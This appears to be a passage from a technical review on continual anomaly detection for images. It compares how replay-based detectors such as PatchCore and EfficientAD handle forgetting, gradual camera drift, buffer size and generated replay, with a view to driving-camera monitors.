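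Results on images depend heavily on the detector. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, Weatherly and Lin (2026) trained detectors on 15 kinds of factory product, one after another. PatchCore, with 100 stored normal images for replay, reached an AUROC of 0.925 with forgetting of only 0.023. The best published method designed for continual learning reached 0.798. EfficientAD, which trains one network to imitate another, stayed near chance at 0.529 despite the same replay. In an earlier benchmark, *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World*, Bugarin, Bugaric and colleagues got 0.81 from EfficientAD with replay on ten of the products, so the low score in the later study may partly reflect its settings.

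Bugarin and colleagues' results are less encouraging for autoencoders. Even with replay, forgetting was 27% for the one detector based on reconstruction, compared with 15% to 19% for three other trained networks and 0.7% for PatchCore. PatchCore updates only its store of patches, so an update can't overwrite what its network has learned. Weatherly and Lin's own detector keeps a separate store for each product, and it reached 0.968 with no forgetting.

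Weatherly and Lin also tested gradual change, which is closer to what happens to a car's camera. They altered images of magnetic tiles in ten steps of increasing strength. With colour changes, PatchCore ranked the images fairly well (AUROC 0.836), but its threshold, set at the 97.5th percentile of its training scores, was badly placed and caught only 53% of defects. When they progressively rotated, shifted and sheared the images, every detector's performance fell to about chance. Replay would therefore work poorly for a camera that had slipped on its mount.

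The amount of stored data can be small. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) found that storing 40 images, about 5 megabytes, gave most of the benefit. Storing 100 gave moderate further gains, and storing 300 added almost nothing more. But these results are averages, and a random sample of 40 images has a 45% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 2% of the data. Even a sample of 100 would miss the group 13% of the time. A builder relying on replay to protect the rare sunny bend should choose some of the stored frames by group.

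The choice of examples also mattered in *TaskFusion* (2026), which tested replay on tabular data. Small synthetic sets made to condense the original data worked better than random samples of the same size. *ReplayCAD* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate replacements for old images instead of storing them, an approach similar to one that Stocco and Tonella had called promising. Four detectors trained with the generated images reached AUROCs of 93.7% to 95.3% on factory products. For a driving monitor, the generator would have to reproduce rare scenes faithfully after learning from only a few examples.
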